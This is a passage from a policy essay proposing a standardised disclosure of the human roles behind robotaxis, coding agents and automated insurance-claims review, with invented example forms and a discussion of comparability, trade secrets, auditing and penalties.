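| If nobody answers | What the machine does, and for how long | A company describes a car waiting in a traffic lane as safely stopped |
| Location and qualifications | The country and state where people work, and the licences and training they need | The public learns about overseas staff from a Senate hearing |
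| Date and software version | The period the figures cover, and the software in use | A company advertises last year's rate for this year's software |

The company has to count everyone whose actions can affect the task, including contractors, customers and people in other countries. Presto's rate left out the workers abroad who typed in the orders.

The company gives separate counts for interventions that approve what the machine does, those that change it and those that replace it. An answer to a factual question counts as a change if the machine then does something it would not otherwise have done. The assistant's "No" about the school bus in Austin would presumably count as a change, even though it contained no driving instruction. The company states how many interventions people made without a request. The regulator chooses one denominator for each sector, so a company can't switch from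 miles to trips when that makes its figures look better.

Response time ends when the answer takes effect. If it ended when somebody opened the request, a company could improve its figure by telling staff to open every request immediately. Requests that a machine resolves by itself before anyone answers go into a separate count.

These definitions make the figures harder to manipulate, but a company could still lower its rate by making its machines less cautious. Regulators should therefore not fine companies for a high rate.

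Companies also object that disclosure could help attackers. Nuro told Markey that the details he wanted could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy, and Waymo warned of a national security risk. This is a good reason to leave out street addresses, network designs and login procedures, none of which the form includes. Knowing that a company's assistants work in Arizona doesn't help anyone break into its network. The busiest-hour figure is more sensitive, because it suggests how many simultaneous requests would overwhelm the staff, so the company could publish it three months late without the date and time. With those limits, the security objection can justify a less precise answer but not a blank field.

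### Three completed forms

All the figures here are invented. The robotaxi company averages 400 cars in service. The coding agent is a commercial product run in its default setting, which requires approval for risky actions. The insurer's software pays most claims automatically and sends about 800 proposed refusals a day to ten doctors.

| Field | Robotaxi fleet | Coding agent | Insurance-claims reviewer |
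|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and powers | Remote assistants advise, and remote drivers can move a stopped car at up to 5 mph | The customer approves, corrects or stops the agent, and the vendor's staff take no part | Doctors accept or reverse each proposed refusal |
| Watching or answering | Answering only | Answering, though the customer may also watch | Checking every proposed refusal before it takes effect, but no payments |
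| Machines per person: median hour, busiest hour | 25 and 40 cars per assistant, 200 and 300 per remote driver | 1.3 and 2.6 agents per signed-in customer | 11 and 30 proposed refusals per doctor per hour |
| Interventions | Per 100 vehicle-hours: 31 approvals, 9 changes, 0.1 replacements | Per 100 hours of agent work: 240 approvals, 70 changes, 5 replacements | Per 1,000 proposed refusals: 940 approvals, 60 changes |
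| Interventions without a request | None | 40 of the 315 | None |
| Response time: median, 95th percentile | 30 and 70 seconds overall, 8 and 15 minutes in the busiest hour | 40 seconds and 50 minutes | 5 hours and 3 days |
| If nobody answers | The car pulls over if it can, or stops in its lane until a crew arrives | The agent waits and takes no further action | The refusal does not take effect, and a supervisor gets the claim after ten days |
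| Location and qualifications | Arizona and Ohio, with a US driving licence, plus a state permit for remote drivers | Wherever the customer is, with no qualification | Texas, with a medical licence but not always in the relevant specialty |
| Date and software version | July to September 2026, versions 8.1 and 8.2 | September 2026, version 4.1 | July to September 2026, rule set 12 |

The robotaxi column shows why a quarterly 95th percentile response time is not enough. During a power cut, 600 cars sent 2,250 requests in an hour to 15 assistants, who could handle only 1,800. By the end of the hour, a new request had to wait 15 minutes. But the power cut accounted for less than 1% of the about 350,000 requests the fleet's staff handled that quarter, so the overall 95th percentile was still 70 seconds. The company therefore has to report response times separately for the busiest hour. The regulator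 would define this as the hour with the most requests per person on duty, which may not be the hour with the most cars on the road.

Five fields can be worded the same way in every sector: the human roles, whether staff watch the system or answer its requests, what happens if nobody answers, staff location and qualifications, and the date and version. The other three need units specific to each sector. A robotaxi company can report cars per assistant, but one claims program may serve a whole insurance company, so an insurer reports cases per doctor per hour instead. A robotaxi company can report interventions per vehicle-hour, while an insurer should report doctors' changes as a share of proposed refusals. Dividing by all claims would make those changes look rare, because many claims are paid automatically.

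A suspiciously fast review is more worrying for a patient than a slow one, whereas the main danger for a car stopped in front of an ambulance is a slow response. The insurer should therefore also disclose how long doctors spend on each case, including the quickest 5%. In this example, the median review takes four minutes, but the quickest 5% take under 40 seconds. A regulator would want to know whether those cases involved simple coding errors or whether the doctors hadn't read the files.

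The coding agent needs a separate form for each permission setting. Turning on automatic approval would remove most of the 240 approvals and, with them, the main protection against a mistaken deletion. Feng and colleagues suggest storing a certificate with an agent's metadata so that developers and other agents can read it. A vendor could store these forms the same way and display the right one when a customer changes the setting.

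Explaining the customer's role clearly might also make an agent easier to use. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give agents instructions because they didn't know how far the agents would go, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling". The first two fields and the entry on unanswered requests would remove some of that uncertainty.

### Comparing one company with another

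A form with fixed definitions would address much of May Mobility's objection that intervention figures could mislead, but the companies' figures would still come from roads that differ in difficulty.

Suppose Company A records 20 interventions per 100 vehicle-hours in the suburbs and 60 in the city centre. If its cars spend half their time in each, its overall rate is 40. Company B operates only in the suburbs and has a rate of 25. Company B looks better overall, although its cars need more help in the suburbs than Company A's do.

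Separate figures for two or three broad types of road would correct this. They would reveal slightly more to competitors, but that seems worthwhile. Figures for every city and hour would reveal much more, with little public benefit. Weather and local traffic would still differ between companies, so the figures by road type would be better for following one company over time than for ranking several, though a large gap between companies would be a reason to ask questions.

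The same caution applies to existing federal data. In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) notes that the agency describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies like for like. Markey argues that the agency should fill this gap. His argument is fair, since journalists and investors will compare companies anyway, using whatever numbers they can find.

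### One sentence for the public

Few passengers will read eight fields before a ten-minute ride. Each company could therefore also publish one sentence, with a link to the full form:

- **Robotaxi:** "Nobody watches this car continuously, but staff elsewhere help it about once every two and a half hours, usually within a minute, and can drive it slowly if it gets stuck."
- **Coding agent:** "You are the only person supervising this agent, which will wait for your approval before risky actions."
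- **Claims reviewer:** "Software can pay your claim, but only a doctor can refuse it, after a review that typically takes four minutes."

The robotaxi sentence should appear in the app before the customer books, the agent sentence on the screen where customers choose a permission setting, and the insurer's sentence in the refusal letter. The sentences leave out a lot, including the queue during the power cut, but each corrects the mistake its reader is most likely to make.

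Nobody has tested these sentences, and research on other standard labels suggests their effect would be modest. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Shangguan and colleagues found that food labels reduced energy intake by about 7% and increased vegetable consumption by about 14%. Manufacturers also changed their recipes, and labelling was associated with a 64% reduction in artificial trans fat and a 9% reduction in sodium. The trans-fat result rests on only a few studies, and publicity about the dangers of trans fat probably contributed to it.

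Early results can also be wrong. Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that this had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the question with better data and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the county's figures before grading began, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

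The food research suggests that some of the benefit of a human-role disclosure could come from companies changing their behaviour. A robotaxi passenger can do little with a response time except decline the ride, but a company that has to publish a 15-minute wait may hire more assistants or reduce the number of requests. Cities, insurers and large employers could also use the full form when they negotiate with a company. This is a guess based on a different industry, and it assumes the published figures are true.

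Privacy labels show what can happen when disclosures aren't independently verified. Apple has required app developers to fill in a standard privacy label since late 2020. In 2022, Kollnig and colleagues looked at iPhone apps and found that, of those whose labels claimed no data collection, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, which is code that can send data about users to other companies. An app can contain such code without using it, so some of those labels may have been accurate. But Apple relied on developers' own descriptions, and customers had no easy way to tell which labels were accurate.

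### Are safety outcomes enough?

Crash rates matter more than anything on the disclosure form when deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road. If a regulator could have only one set of figures, it should choose crashes and mileage. A passenger may also reasonably care more about Waymo's low rate of serious crashes than about who assists the car remotely.

But outcomes reflect a company's past staffing. If a company triples its fleet without hiring more assistants, its crash record will still come mostly from the period with more help per car, while the machines-per-person field will show the change in the next report. Serious crashes are also too rare to give a small company a quick warning. A fleet that averages two a year will have four or more in about one year out of seven by chance alone.

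Outcome figures can also mislead. Tesla's finance chief reportedly said that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a human. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists several faults in the company's comparisons:

- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national count of crashes that ended with a vehicle being towed, which includes many milder ones.
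- It compared its own fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks some modern safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on automatic data transmission, which can fail when a crash destroys the equipment.

The third choice matters most for the human role. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, NHTSA's rule covers the crash but Tesla's statistic leaves it out. Markey and Richard Blumenthal, the letter's other signatory, are persistent critics of Tesla, so a regulator should check their claims against Tesla's own data. According to the letter, NHTSA doesn't require independent verification of the safety statistics companies publish.

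Crash reports also omit harm without a collision, such as a stopped car blocking an ambulance. Outcomes are much harder to observe in claims review. A patient who pays a $350 bill they didn't owe may never appeal, so outsiders can judge the review by little except the time doctors spend and the decisions they make.

Outcomes should therefore take priority, especially for vehicles, but the human role still matters. Regulators need crash data to judge a service's record, and they need the disclosure form to judge whether that record is likely to last as the service grows.

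### Trade secrets and two precedents

The companies' most serious objection, that competitors would learn from the figures, applies to fewer fields than their letters suggest. All seven companies told Markey what their remote staff can do and where they work, and most explained what happens if the connection fails. They kept secret the intervention rate, the detailed response times and, at most companies, the number of machines per person.

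Even the operator-to-vehicle ratio is not consistently secret. Waymo's letter to Markey lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among its confidential business information, but also gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet, from which an overall ratio can be calculated.

#### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Tesla kept its crash narratives confidential until May 2026, arguing that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public. According to Electrek (2026), it was the only company with automated vehicles to redact every narrative. Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility and the robotaxi company Avride all filed detailed public accounts. Waymo and Zoox have continued to expand, so publishing narratives evidently doesn't prevent a robotaxi company from growing.

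The narratives Tesla released included facts about other drivers' mistakes, which helped the company, and facts about its remote drivers, which embarrassed it. The public needed both kinds of facts to understand the service.

The change seems to have applied only to the robotaxis. In its June letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office complained that Tesla still regularly redacted details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving in customers' cars. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether redacted information is confidential, so the agency can apparently reject a company's confidentiality claim. The senators asked why it had not rejected Tesla's.

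This precedent weakens broad claims of financial harm, but a crash narrative describes only one event, whereas a rival could use an intervention rate to judge how well the whole system works.

#### Waymo's 2022 lawsuit

Waymo's case against the California DMV is more relevant here because some of the disputed records concerned Waymo's support staff. In early 2021, Waymo applied to the DMV for a deployment permit and answered follow-up questions. That October, the DMV told Waymo that somebody had requested the application and answers under California's public-records law.

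Waymo supplied a redacted version. According to Techwire, a news site about government technology, the redactions covered large parts of the documents, including some of the DMV's own questions. The requester objected, and Waymo agreed to release a little more. But the DMV said it would publish everything unless a court ordered it not to, and Waymo sued in January 2022.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Waymo argued in Sacramento County Superior Court that the records described how its vehicles carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support personnel. California lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and the judge had no evidence of either. She found that Waymo was very likely to win and would suffer great harm if the records were published before the case was decided,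 while nobody had shown that a delay would hurt the public.

The law firm O'Hagan Meyer (2022) confirms that the court granted a preliminary injunction on 22 February. The ruling is limited as a precedent for secrecy because Waymo had no opponent. The DMV formally declined to oppose the injunction, and the person who had requested the records never appeared. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) calls that absence a key factor. Nobody argued that the public needed to know how Waymo's cars depend on its staff, so the court didn't weigh that interest against Waymo's. A preliminary injunction also only keeps things as they are until a full decision.

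The case shows that public-records requests are a poor way to get these figures. A requester would have to find out that the records exist, challenge the redactions and pay lawyers to fight a large company. A law requiring companies to publish the eight fields would remove much of that burden.

Companies could still challenge such a law. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a US federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, because it took their trade secrets without compensation. But while a rival could use an ingredient list to copy a product, it couldn't learn how to build a car from a figure such as "nine changes per 100 vehicle-hours". Companies would have a stronger case against a law that required detailed session logs.

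#### A workable compromise

Waymo's fear of revealing its engineering progress is plausible for the detailed metrics it keeps by city and time of day. A national figure for each broad type of road would reveal less, particularly if published after a three-month delay. All the companies in a sector should publish on the same day, so that none has to disclose its rate while its rivals keep theirs secret. Operating manuals, city-level figures and records of individual sessions could stay confidential, with the regulator still able to see them.

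A rival would still learn something from the rate. But the companies use public roads and ask the public to believe that their vehicles drive themselves, so it seems reasonable to expect a delayed summary in return. The objection is fairly weak against a rule that applies to everyone, though it remains strong against voluntary disclosure.

### Checking the answers

The companies already keep many of the records an auditor would need. Interiano writes that Aurora starts recording as soon as a remote assistant opens the software and links each session to that person's user ID. The other companies' letters describe similar practices. Waymo logs every interaction, and Tesla reviews a selection of sessions every week. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts and stores their proposals in the vehicle's log.

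An auditor could check the robotaxi form in four steps:

1. **Compare the session logs with the vehicles' logs.** Each session should leave a record at both ends, so a company would have to alter both to hide one.
2. **Compare staff rosters with login and door-badge records.** This shows how many people were actually available in the busiest hour, and whether any of them were on a break.
3. **Watch a random sample of recordings.** The auditor, not the company, should choose the sample and decide whether each person approved, changed or replaced the machine's work. If 300 sessions contain no classification errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.
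4. **Visit the operations centre without notice.** The auditor can follow live requests from the vehicle to the answer and measure the response times independently.

These checks depend on companies keeping the evidence. After a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to the assistant, and it deletes its logs when their retention periods expire. An auditor who wanted to know what the assistant had seen would have to rely on the screen recording. A disclosure rule should therefore require companies to keep sampled recordings for at least a year and strictly limit access to them, because they may show passengers or passers-by.

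The insurer needs the same kind of check, with reviewing times instead of vehicle logs and some planted errors to test whether the doctors notice them. The coding agent is harder to check. Its logs may contain customers' private code, though the auditor mostly needs only the time and type of each request and answer. A larger problem is that the vendor can record that a customer clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. The form should therefore describe the 240 approvals as clicks, without implying that anyone reviewed the actions carefully.

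Outside auditors can already assess remote staff, as TÜV SÜD did at Waymo in 2025. Waymo believes it was the first company to be audited against the industry's guide to remote assistance, but it didn't publish an intervention rate from the audit. An audit of the disclosure form would have to check the numbers as well, and the regulator should approve the auditor so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

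#### The cost to small companies

Audits would be expensive for a start-up with ten vehicles. Filling in the form should cost less, because a company that lets people control or advise machines remotely has good safety reasons to log what those people do. The regulator's costs look manageable too. California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a financial analysis of the March version of the staffing bill, estimated that the DMV would need a one-time sum of about $115,000 to write the new rules. It called the cost of posting companies' summary statistics "minor and absorbable". These estimates don't cover what a small company would spend on collecting the data.

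Small fleets also produce unreliable numbers. If remote drivers take control three times in a quarter, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to nine times a quarter. Small companies could therefore publish once a year, and the regulator could audit a random few instead of all of them. The cost objection justifies this lighter procedure, but not an exemption. Small companies should still fill in every field, because a car that blocks a fire station causes the same problem whatever the size of its fleet.

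#### Penalties

Honest mistakes are inevitable in the first few reports, and a company that corrects one promptly shouldn't face a fine. The penalty for a deliberately false answer should exceed the advantage the company gained from it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already makes it a criminal offence to give some kinds of false safety information. Having a named executive sign each form would make it harder for the company to blame a junior analyst or a vague definition.

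Fines alone are not enough, since a regulator may waive them for a company in poor financial health, as the SEC did for Presto. The threat of losing its permit or having to withdraw its autonomy label would probably give such a company a stronger reason to tell the truth.
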